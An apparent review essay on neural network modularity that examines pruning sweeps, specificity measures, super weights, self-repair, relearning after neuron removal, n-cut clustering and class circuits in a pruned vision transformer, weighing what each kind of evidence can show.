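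Even if a unit is specific to a task, it may not contain a general skill. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and counted the units that appeared in at least half of the circuits. In the typical case, these common units made up 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. So most of the neurons used in one addition are not used in most others. These neurons may be specific to particular numbers or phrasings, and the general skill may be visible only in how they combine.

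### What a sweep in a better basis should show

Individual neurons are one possible basis, or set of directions, for describing a layer's activations. If skills are separate features along other directions, a sweep that removes those directions should produce a more sharply bent trajectory than a sweep over neurons for the same two tasks. Specificities that looked smoothly distributed for neurons should cluster near 1, −1 and 0. Where features overlap, removing one should still do some damage to the retained task, unless the researcher subtracts each feature only when it is active.

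One control is to remove randomly chosen directions instead of neurons. If neurons have no special status, this should separate two tasks about as well. The successful sweeps suggest that random directions would do worse, at least in feed-forward layers.

The most common way to look for a better basis is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of such learned features are neither consistent across examples nor specific to tasks. This is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive, because the learned directions may not be the ones the network uses. According to Shi and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several. Autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values also score nearly as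 well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

This makes the view hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failed sweep on a poor choice of directions. The view is easier to test if researchers fix the directions in advance, using data that play no part in the sweep. Michaud and colleagues also raise a more radical possibility, that a model's abilities come from a single general algorithm rather than a large collection of task-specific circuits. In that case, no choice of directions would separate those abilities cleanly.

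## Whether a smooth curve shows a graded network

A network with no graded units can produce a smooth trajectory, just as a graded network does. This can happen in the sharp network from the earlier comparison, where half the units serve only the target task and the other half only the retained task, if the importance scores are noisy. Suppose each unit has a rank r from 0 (pruned first) to 1 (pruned last), and the unit at rank r serves the target task with probability 1 − r. The first units pruned then nearly all serve the target task, those in the middle are an even mixture, and the last nearly all serve the retained task.

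Pruning a fraction f of this network removes target units that make up

∫₀^f (1 − r) dr = f − f²/2

of all its units. The target task started with half the units, so it loses 2f − f² of its performance and keeps (1 − f)². The retained task loses f²/2 out of a half, so it keeps 1 − f². These are exactly the formulas for the evenly graded network. The two trajectories coincide at every point, and both networks have a separability of 67 per cent.

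In the same way, a modular network can match the curve of any graded network, because the curve shows only the total effect of what each step removes. Removing 100 units that each do 70 per cent of their work for code and 30 per cent for text has the same effect as removing 70 code units and 30 text units. One curve therefore can't show whether a network is graded or modular.

The scores don't have to be very bad for a sharp network to produce a smooth curve. In this sharp network, the ranking puts one in six pairs of a target unit and a retained unit in the wrong order. In any sharp network of this kind, the area under the trajectory equals the share of such pairs in the wrong order. If the larger models that scored 65 to 75 per cent for code against text were perfectly sharp, their rankings would have misordered only about 12 to 18 per cent of pairs.

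Because noise can smooth out a sharp bend in a curve but doesn't create one, a curve that bends more sharply than graded units allow is better evidence for sharp units than a smooth curve is for graded units. This assumes that the performance measure doesn't cause the bend.

Repeating the sweep with several kinds of score helps control for noise in the scores. In *Dissecting Language Models*, the choice of measure made little difference for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered substantially for Galactica's. The Galactica curves therefore depend partly on the scoring, and the smooth spread of neuron scores also came from a Galactica model. However, all the measures in that study use activity and may share the same errors, so a second score should estimate the effect of removal in another way, for example from gradients.

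Siam and colleagues describe a weakness in their score, which divides the difference between a neuron's average activity on the speciality and on other tasks by its standard deviation. A neuron with an activity of 0.5 on maths and 0.8 on conversation can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on maths. The ratio in *Dissecting Language Models* would be different for the two neurons, at 0.63 and 0.25. Siam and colleagues think that their sweep removed many moderately useful neurons of the first kind, and that the accumulated losses made the decline steeper.

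### Many skills inside one task

Predicting code involves skills such as closing brackets, recalling the names of functions and finishing comments in English. Suppose there are 20 such skills, each responsible for 5 per cent of the tokens and each with a small module that fails all at once. If every pruning step destroys one module, accuracy on code falls in a straight line, by 5 points a step, although no skill declines gradually. The trajectory can also bend smoothly. Predicting general text seldom uses the bracket module but often uses the one for English comments, so pruning reaches the comment module late, and each step reduces performance on text more than the last.

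Bundling can make a single unit look graded too. For example, if lists make up 4 per cent of the tokens in the code dataset and 1 per cent in the text dataset, a neuron that recognises only numbered lists will be four times as active on code, which gives it a specificity of 0.6. That figure depends on what the datasets contain, so a text dataset with more lists would lower it without any change in the network.

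*Dissecting Language Models* raises the related question of whether pruning code removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. To find out, researchers can divide the target into narrower tasks and measure each one during the same sweep. If the separate curves drop steeply at different steps, the overall curve was smooth because it bundled those tasks together. If they also slope gently, bundling doesn't explain the smoothness. But the tasks can become too narrow, because a test of one fact or phrase may only show where the network stores that item.

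### Backup parts and wide steps

Suppose one module supplies all of a network's performance on the target task, and an idle backup could supply 60 per cent of it. Pruning the module then lowers performance only to 60 per cent. If the researcher scores the units only once, before pruning, the backup gets a low score because it is idle, and the sweep may remove many units that serve the retained task before it reaches the backup. The target task then seems to depend on units throughout the ranking, although it depends on only two sets. The researcher can control for this by scoring the units again after each cut.

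The first known case of such self-repair came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the name into the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how later heads compensated after researchers disabled all three. Two "negative" heads, which normally push against the name, accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Other heads compensated through a different kind of mechanism. So in this model, part of the repair fits the account by Ahmad and colleagues, in which opposing components push less, and part seems to need another explanation.

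*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found imperfect repair even on the 2 per cent of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect. Removing the head on those tokens did a little damage, but less than the head's contribution would suggest.

Re-scoring by activity should find a backup that switches on, but it may miss an opposing component that becomes less active. In OPT-1.3B, sweeps with and without re-scoring hardly differed in the early steps, so backups that switch on probably don't explain the early part of the curve.

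Wide pruning steps can also hide a boundary. In a model with 250,000 feed-forward neurons, a step of 2 per cent removes 5,000. A module of 500 neurons could disappear in the first step along with 4,500 others, and the graph would show only a line between two points. The graphs in *Dissecting Language Models* are also smoothed between steps, with individual points marked only for the largest models, so the smoothing could hide a sharp bend.

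Siam and colleagues pruned in steps of about 5 per cent and cut every layer by the same proportion. But the early layers of their models were mostly more active on the other tasks, while the middle layers were more active on the speciality. An equal cut can therefore remove useful neurons from one layer while sparing less useful ones in another. Ranking neurons across the whole network would reduce this problem, and smaller steps would show the curve's shape in more detail. Since re-scoring takes time, a researcher could use the smallest steps only where the curve starts to bend.

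### Thresholds in the measure of performance

A sudden drop in accuracy can be as misleading as a smooth curve. Accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes much less certain of the right token, whereas log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to that token, changes whenever the probability does. If each pruning step halves the probability of the right token while the strongest wrong one stays at 0.15, log-loss rises by the same amount at every step, but accuracy drops only when the right token's probability falls below 0.15.

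| Pruning steps | Probability of right token | Top choice | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | right | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | right | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.20 | right | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.10 | wrong | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | wrong | 3.00 |

Each step raises the log-loss by the same amount, 0.69, but accuracy on this token drops from 100 per cent to zero at the third step. If most questions in a test cross the threshold at about the same time, steady damage will look like the collapse of a module.

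Other collapses are real. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set three neurons to zero, one after another, in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first and 0.46 after the second, and "Paris" was still the top answer both times. After the third, the probability was 0.000005 and "Paris" ranked 30,698th. The log-losses are about 0.3, 0.8 and 12.2, so the drop after the third neuron appears in both measures.

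Accuracy can also stay fairly high after a model has lost the ability to predict ordinary text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing two weights from the language model OLMo-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.6 to 42,024, but lowered its accuracy on four-choice science questions only from 73 to 60.5 per cent. To get a question right, the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than each of the three wrong ones, even if all four probabilities were very low.

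Reporting log-loss alongside accuracy helps show whether a curve is smooth only because of the measure used. *Dissecting Language Models* reported both, and the loss curves led to the same main conclusions, so the gradual decline in its models is not just a product of the accuracy measure. Both tasks also need equally strict tests, because otherwise general damage can look selective.

### A few units that everything needs

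The two weights in OLMo-7B are super weights, single weights whose removal ruins a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, identified them in several families of models, with at most six in any one model. Setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero halved the model's average accuracy on seven tests, from 70 to 35 per cent, and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. As a control, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, which lowered accuracy by less than one point.

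These weights lie in the part of a feed-forward layer that writes to the residual stream, usually early in the model. They produce one enormous activation there, which persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. They also lower the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81 per cent probability, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the enormous activation recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so it explains only part of the effect.

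Units like these may have caused the sudden collapse of Llama 2 7B in *Dissecting Language Models*. The researchers suspect that pruning deleted a very active neuron and upset normalisation, the rescaling of values between layers. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 values, one of size 100 and the rest of size 1. Their root mean square is about 3.3, and normalisation divides each value by it. If pruning removes the large value, the root mean square falls to 1, so the other values come out about 3.3 times as large as they did before pruning. Yu and colleagues found a super weight in the same model, and pruning the feed-forward neuron that contains it would remove it.

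It is harder to say how common such units are. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models using weights that Yu and colleagues had already located. In five others, they removed the two largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. This doesn't show that those five models are robust, since a weight can be large without being vital. Two of the five were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Qin and colleagues found that removing four neurons from the versions of these two models trained to follow instructions raised perplexity to hundreds of thousands or more.

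Models differ in how fragile they are. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares two models that handle both images and text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, disabling the same five neurons was enough to cause a collapse for all ten object categories tested, while InstructBLIP collapsed only when at least 1,200 were disabled. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar dependence on larger parts, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of a model's many experts, and a very small number of experts are critical to the model.

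A pruning sweep aimed at code may accidentally remove a vital unit and cause a drop in performance unrelated to any code module. A control that removes weights of matching size doesn't rule this out, because size doesn't identify vital units. A better check is to measure performance on a third, unrelated task at every step. If that collapses too, the researcher can restore the units removed in the last step, find the vital one, exempt it from pruning and continue.

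Vital units also make random controls unreliable when there are only a few runs. A run that removes 10 per cent of neurons at random has a one in ten chance of removing any particular neuron, so two runs will both miss it about four times in five. A targeted sweep may also do less damage than a random one partly because its ranking avoids vital units, which are active on every task. Siam and colleagues compared their sweeps with only two random runs, so this could explain some of the advantage they found.

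### Collapse and recovery in maths and code models

In the same study, pruning about 10 per cent of the neurons most selective for maths or code made performance on that speciality collapse. The loss of units vital to the whole model is unlikely to be the full explanation, because performance on other tasks stayed relatively stable. Pruning the least selective neurons instead harmed the other tasks more and the speciality much less. This reversal is good evidence that the two groups of neurons do different things. But the sweep has only one measurement between an intact model and a useless one, at about 5 per cent, when the models were already close to failure. That is too few to tell whether the loss was abrupt or merely fast.

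The pruned models' writing complicates the results further. Siam and colleagues counted how often a model repeated itself endlessly or failed to stop. They also gave the models that had lost their least selective neurons two rounds of further training on maths or code. The table shows the effect after about 35 per cent of those neurons had been removed.

| Model | Solved: intact | Solved: pruned | Solved: retrained | Failed to stop: pruned | Failed to stop: retrained |
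|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94% | 58% | 74% | 99.6% | 18.1% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84% | 22% | 51% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| Code, 7B | 85% | 43% | 68% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Code, 1.5B | 63% | 7% | 31% | 92.0% | 1.5% |

The larger maths model often solved the problem and then kept repeating itself, and the researchers counted these answers as correct. In other cases, it started repeating itself before it reached an answer. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which deals with repetition in pruned models, cites earlier work showing that each repeated token makes another repetition more likely. Slight damage can therefore trigger a loop that ruins a whole answer, even if the model still has most of the skill.

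Retraining removed most of the loops and restored some of the lost performance, but it could have done so by reteaching the models. A cleaner control is to measure log-loss on correct solutions that the model didn't write. The model then predicts each token from the correct text before it, so its own loops can't affect the result.

### What relearning reveals

Older work on small models suggests that a skill that recovers after further training may have been relearned. Recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the skill survived the pruning or that it never had a definite location. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, the overall score for finding names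 fell from 0.94 to 0.03 out of 1, then rose to 0.92 after two passes through the training data.

The concept had partly moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the highest proportion of neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining, an earlier layer did. The neurons that came to respond to place names had tended to respond to related words already. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", for example, and came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. The researchers warn that this relationship is loose, but it suggests how a network could recover quickly even if the original mechanism had not survived, since retraining could adapt neurons that already responded to related words.

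Random pruning is an important control here too. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.39, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. Evidently, the neurons ranked highest were not the most important ones for the task. Lo and colleagues give no random comparison for DistilBERT, so its much larger fall may be due as much to losing half its neurons as to which half was removed.

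The place where a network relearns a skill is also weak evidence of where the skill was before, because the weights that do the most damage when removed are not necessarily the best ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only OLMo-1B's super weights to improve its score on the science questions, and accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, though they did this in only a single run.

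To interpret recovery, researchers need to know how much training it took. *Dissecting Language Models* mentions a measure of this kind, the anamnesis index, but does not use it because retraining large models takes a lot of compute. It would be useful to compare the pruned network with one that has never learned the target task but is otherwise as capable. If the pruned network needs just as much training, little that was useful for the task survived. If it learns faster, some of the original mechanism may remain, or related skills may be helping it learn.

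## Whether pruning reveals modules or creates them

A network that looks modular after pruning may already have had separate parts, obscured by many weak connections. Or the parts may have formed because pruning deleted the connections between them, or because further training rearranged the remaining weights. In pruning sweeps, researchers measure the damage without retraining the network, so retraining can't have created the modules. But many studies of sparse networks train and prune together, so the modules they find may not have existed before pruning.

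### Clusters in the weights of small networks

Early evidence came from studies of structural modularity, which is how a network's connections are grouped, regardless of what the groups do. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then continued training while gradually removing 90 per cent of the weights.

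They treated each network as a graph in which the points are neurons and the strength of each link is the absolute value of the weight. They then used spectral clustering to find groups. Let A be the matrix of link strengths between neurons, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The method takes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. These eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can then sort the neurons into groups.

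The quality of a grouping is its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving group i) / (total link strength of the neurons in group i)

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, so a lower n-cut means a more modular network. The researchers compared each network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights, including the zeros, within every layer. The claim that pruned networks are often more modular than about 99.7 per cent of random ones means that their n-cuts were often lower than those of all 320 copies.

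| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

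In five of the six rows, the trained networks were more modular on average than their shuffled copies, but the differences are small. With four groups, an n-cut of 2 means that about half of a group's link strength leads outside the group, and even at the lowest average in the table, about 43 per cent does. Filan and colleagues describe the networks as still "rather monolithic". On CIFAR-10 without dropout, five of the ten networks were less modular than all of their own shuffled copies. Low accuracy does not obviously explain this, because the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate on new images and nine of them passed the test.

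The effect of dropout surprised the researchers, who thought that switching off random neurons during training might make each neuron rely on many others and so blur any groups. The result fits the suspicion in *Dissecting Language Models* that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although an n-cut measures only the wiring between neurons.

To test whether the groups mattered, Filan and colleagues divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten groups and disabled the part of a group in a single layer. Disabling some of these parts reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Because the researchers measured accuracy on the whole task, they could tell that some groups were important but not whether different groups did different jobs.

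### Separating the effects of learning and pruning

Deleting weak links can make a network look more modular even if nothing else changes. Suppose a network has two groups of neurons. Each neuron has ten links of strength 1 within its own group and ten of strength 0.5 to the other, so a third of its link strength goes to the other group. Removing the weaker half of the links reduces that share to zero. In one sense pruning has revealed the groups, because the links inside them were already stronger. But the original network may have relied on the weak links, in which case it did not consist of two independent modules.

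Filan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pruning from that of learning by training networks on random pixels with random labels. The networks learned nothing from 60,000 such images, but those without dropout memorised the labels when trained for longer on 3,000 images. The table shows the average n-cuts for networks without dropout.

| Network | Before pruning | After pruning | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 copies |
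|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 2.34 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 of 10 |
| Memorised the labels | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

Before pruning, neither the networks that had memorised something nor those that had learned nothing looked more modular than untrained networks, which had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. After pruning, the networks that had learned nothing were more modular than before, but no more modular than their shuffled copies, which had equally few weights. Only the networks that had memorised something ended up with n-cuts well below those of their copies. In this experiment, networks became more modular than expected by chance only if they had both learned something and been pruned.

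Learning may have formed groups before pruning that the n-cut could not detect among so many weak weights, or the groups may have formed during the pruning phase, when the networks trained for another 100 epochs (passes through the data), as many as before pruning. Measuring the n-cut after pruning without further training would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also shuffled only the surviving weights, leaving the zeros in place. These copies were more modular than fully shuffled ones, which suggests that some of the modularity came from which weights pruning had removed. The trained networks were more modular still, so the sizes of the surviving weights also seem to have contributed.

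### Building the separation in

Another approach is to fix the sparsity before training and see whether specialisation follows. Béna and Goodman did this in 2021 with a network of two halves, each of which read one digit. They fixed the number of links between the halves, and training could move these links but not add any.

There is no agreed way to measure whether a half has specialised, so they used three:

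- They passed each half's output through only five neurons, froze the network, and retrained the connections from those five neurons to name either the half's own digit or the other one. Without this bottleneck, retraining worked well even when the half's recurrent weights were random, so it revealed nothing about what the half had learned.
- They trained a mask that kept only the 5 per cent of weights most useful for naming one digit, and counted how many of those weights were in each half.
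- They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a half's activity remained. A half that specialises in the unchanged digit should hardly react.

All three measures of specialisation rose as the links became sparser. The first and third began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the links remained. The mask measure rose from the start, but not substantially until about 11 per cent remained. Because the researchers set the number of links themselves, the experiment shows that sparse wiring can cause specialisation.

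Sparsity doesn't impose modules on every task, though. Béna and Goodman (2025) report that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were tightly limited. Specialisation also varied as the network ran, depending on when and how much information could pass between its two halves.

### Penalising weights during training

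Sparsity can produce modules without anyone deciding where they should be. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and no built-in modules. Each network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The five tasks shared the hidden layers but had separate outputs.

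The networks minimised their average error on the five tasks plus a penalty:

λ · Σ (average of |w| over the weights w in one matrix)

The sum runs over the network's weight matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on |w| pushes weights that contribute little all the way to zero. The researchers label the strengths in this experiment 0, 1, 5 and 10, where the label 5 corresponds to λ = 1.

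After training, they estimated how much each weight mattered for each task by setting the weight to zero and measuring the average squared change in that task's outputs. To follow specialisation during training, they used a quicker method that estimated this change from gradients. With both methods, they counted a weight as important for a task if its score was in the top quarter for that task within its matrix and above a very small minimum.

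Their selectivity measure, M, is high when each important weight serves one task. Let p_r be the share of a weight's importance that belongs to task r, counting only the tasks for which the weight passed the cut-off. The selectivity of that weight is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

z is 0 for a weight that serves all five tasks equally and 1 for a weight that serves only one. It is 0.375 for a weight that serves two tasks equally and 0.17 for one that serves three equally. M is the average of z over the active weights in a layer's matrix, with more important weights counting for more.

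Without a penalty, the median M in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 at the end of training, equivalent to weights shared by two or three tasks. With a penalty of strength 5 it was 0.883, equivalent to weights that make about 95 per cent of their contribution to one task and the rest to another. Raising the strength to 10 did not increase the median further. The second layer reached intermediate values, and the first remained only weakly specialised. Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute features needed for several tasks, and that later layers can separate the tasks more easily.

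The timing suggests that the penalty shaped this organisation during training. At strength 5, M in the deepest layer was 0.516 after 1,000 epochs and rose to 0.883 by epoch 5,000. A penalty on w², which shrinks weights but seldom makes them exactly zero, did not have the same effect. It left the deeper layers less specialised, and more weights were selected for a task but did it less well on their own.

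The main untested choice is the cut-off, which Shi and colleagues fixed at the 75th percentile in both the main experiments and the supplement. A cut-off like this can make a difference of degree look like sharp specialisation. If a weight is just important enough to count for addition but falls just short for multiplication, the calculation leaves out its contribution to multiplication and z becomes 1.

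This is unlikely to explain the rise in M. Under strong penalties, the researchers' rule selected far less than a quarter of the weights. In any one matrix, that can happen only if so many scores are close to zero that the tiny minimum alone determines which weights are excluded. The percentile therefore matters most in networks without a penalty, where it would usually make M too high. Correcting it should widen the gap between 0.277 and 0.883, although testing several cut-offs would be better evidence.

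The researchers also kept only the weights selected for one task and switched off the others. The network largely preserved its performance on that task and did worse on the rest. But they scored correct bits, not whole answers, and random guessing gets about half the bits right, so a network that had lost a task completely could still keep at least half of its original score.

They also connected the selected sets as separate components without retraining them. To compute a(a + b), they fed a and the output of the addition component into the multiplication component. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, this worked at least as well as the original network on that task. It also worked without a penalty, although the components were much larger and more diffuse. So the ordinary networks also had some reusable parts, and the penalty concentrated them into fewer weights.

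### Pruning a trained vision transformer

The networks above were sparse during some or all of their training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, an image classifier already trained on 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the activity of its input, then removes the same fraction of each neuron's incoming weights, starting with the lowest-scoring. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent and retrained the remaining weights for two epochs, keeping the removed ones at zero.

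To measure structural modularity, Zhang divided each feed-forward block into 12 groups by spectral clustering and subtracted its n-cut from the average for shuffled copies. This difference, called the modularity gap, is larger for more modular networks. To test whether decisions had also become simpler, Zhang looked for class circuits, which are small sets of nodes that still reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to a class when every other node is set to its average activation. The nodes include single neurons, dimensions of the model's internal signals, and the query, key and value parts of attention heads.

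| Measure | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Shared core relative to circuit size | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The weights became much more modular, but the circuits didn't become smaller. Relative to circuit size, the shared core (the nodes that appear in at least 90 per cent of the class circuits) changed little at 70 per cent pruning and grew by about 11 per cent at 90 per cent pruning, so the circuits didn't become more separate either.

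Most of the added structural modularity came from which weights were removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the zeros in place, the gap for the 70 per cent pruned model was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Wanda set those weights to zero before any retraining, and retraining without pruning left the gap unchanged at 0.27, so retraining was not the main source of the increase in this model. The original weights were already more modular than shuffled ones, so pruning may have increased an existing contrast, as in the example of the two groups.

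Zhang took several precautions to separate the effect of pruning from the effects of other changes. The first was a control, in which the original model was retrained by the same procedure without being pruned. Retraining alone made the last block's neurons worse at distinguishing classes, lowering their average score from 0.853 to 0.773, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pruned and retrained model scored 0.791. Compared with the control, pruning made the neurons slightly more specialised, though a comparison with the original model would have suggested the opposite.

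Retraining alone added 0.24 percentage points to the share of nodes needed for a circuit, and pruning to 70 per cent added another 0.58. Zhang also retrained some pruned models to imitate the original model's predictions instead of the correct labels. The circuits in these models were also larger than the original's.

### Comparing circuits fairly

A circuit can be smaller because it reproduces the model's decisions less well, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. For each class, Zhang used the fidelity of the least faithful circuit from any of the models as the target, then removed nodes from the other circuits until they were as small as possible while still meeting that target.

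Fidelity here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a heavily pruned model identifies only 30 of 100 images as alligators, a useless circuit that always answers "not an alligator" would agree with it on 70 of them, but its kappa would be zero. When Zhang matched circuits by simple agreement instead of kappa, they took up 14.2 per cent of the nodes in one 90 per cent pruned model, compared with 15.9 per cent.

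LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, causes a different problem. It divides values by their overall spread, so leaving out most of the nodes can make the remaining signals stronger, as removing one very large value did in the earlier example. A few nodes can then compensate for many missing ones. Zhang prevented this with the LayerNorm clamp, which divides by

max(s_full, s)

where s is the spread in the circuit and s_full is the spread in the full model on the same image. The remaining signals can no longer gain strength because others have gone.

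The clamp matters because the original model's circuits depended more on this amplification than the circuits of the 90 per cent pruned models did. Without the clamp, pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the originals in a check on 20 classes, but the differences were within the margin of error. Pruned circuits were not clearly smaller in any other setting Zhang tried. The finding that they are larger is less secure. When Zhang gave the excluded nodes their activations from other images instead of their average activations, circuits were still larger at 70 per cent pruning, but there was no clear difference at 90 per cent.

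Another experiment suggests that the original model already depended on particular weights for particular classes. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the weights in one step, without retraining, then restored some of those inside a class's original circuit. This recovered 93 per cent of the confidence in the correct class that the model had lost, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes recovered at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after pruning and returned to 92 after Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit.

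So the unpruned model had class-specific circuits, but they overlapped. The nodes common to nearly all of them made up 2.66 per cent of the model, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share. Pruning damaged these circuits without making them more distinct.

### Why sparse training and later pruning may differ

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by contrast, found that language models trained with most of their weights at zero had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models.

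Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Suppose a dense network spreads a feature over 100 neurons, each supplying 1 per cent of it. Wanda removes 70 per cent of each neuron's incoming weights but leaves all 100 neurons in place, and a circuit that uses the feature may still need most of them. Training a network with few connections throughout favours representing the feature with two or three neurons instead. Two epochs of retraining may be too few for a pruned network to reorganise in this way. Filan and colleagues, by contrast, pruned their small networks during half or more of training.

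Neither pruning method in Zhang's study scored weights by class, so neither favoured separate circuits for different classes. Training on a suitable objective can concentrate a function, and results from the training stages of OLMo-3-7B suggest that this happens for harmful responses. The most direct test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, as Zhang proposes.

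The contrast with language models is also less clear than the figure of 16 suggests, because that figure counts edges (connections), while Zhang's main comparison counts nodes. Counted in weights, the pruned vision circuits were also much smaller than the originals, by factors of about 3 and 9. But pruning had removed weights everywhere, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. A model trained with few connections could have fewer edges in its circuits for the same reason, so the edge count alone doesn't show that fewer nodes take part in each decision. Zhang also cites Jacob Drori's warning, in the 2026 critique *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, that circuits found by training masks can follow rules the model doesn't use.

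A network can have small circuits without having specialised clusters. Zhang describes work by Golechha and colleagues (2025), who trained convolutional image classifiers to have cleanly separated clusters of weights. The circuits for each class became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

Small circuits may not require sparse training. In another study that Zhang describes, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of trained language models as products of sparse factors and found smaller circuits at the same fidelity. Unlike pruning, this method replaces the model's original units with new ones. A dense model may therefore contain relatively simple circuits that run along combinations of its units, as the third view predicts, and deleting individual weights would not expose them.

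## Measurements that would tell the pictures apart

Networks with very different structures can have the same pruning trajectory, so researchers need more detailed measurements to distinguish between sharp modules, graded units and skills without a location. They can remove units one at a time, compare many tasks at once, build up a circuit from nothing, or damage the same network from two directions. All of these methods can mislead, so it helps to try them first on networks with a known structure.

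### The distribution of specificity

The most direct test measures how specific each unit is to task A or task B. The researcher removes one unit at a time, records the rise in log-loss on each task, and puts the unit back. Dividing each rise by the average rise for that task over all units gives a for task A and b for task B, and the unit's specificity is s = (a − b)/(a + b). Without this division, if removing units typically raised the loss on B twice as much as on A, every evenly shared unit would have a specificity of −1/3.

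Measurement error can obscure both the separate peaks that sharp modules should produce and the continuous spread expected of graded units. If a unit hardly matters to either task, a and b are mostly noise and s can take almost any value. To limit this problem, the researcher can keep only units whose total harm is at least 20 times the typical error. To estimate that error, the researcher shuffles the task labels, which splits the examples from both tasks at random into two fake tasks, and measures the units again. Every unit's true specificity is now 0, so any remaining spread is noise.

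The shuffled labels show whether units differ in specificity at all, but not whether they fall into groups. One way to look for groups is the dip test:

dip = min over F of [max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|]

F_n(x) is the share of units with values up to x, and F ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The dip is the distance between the data and the closest single-peaked distribution. Researchers compare it with the dips of samples of the same size from a flat distribution. They can also fit one bell curve, then mixtures of two or three, and accept the extra curves only if they better predict the values of units left out of the fit. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, even a trivial bump can pass either test, so the depth of the valley between the peaks also matters.

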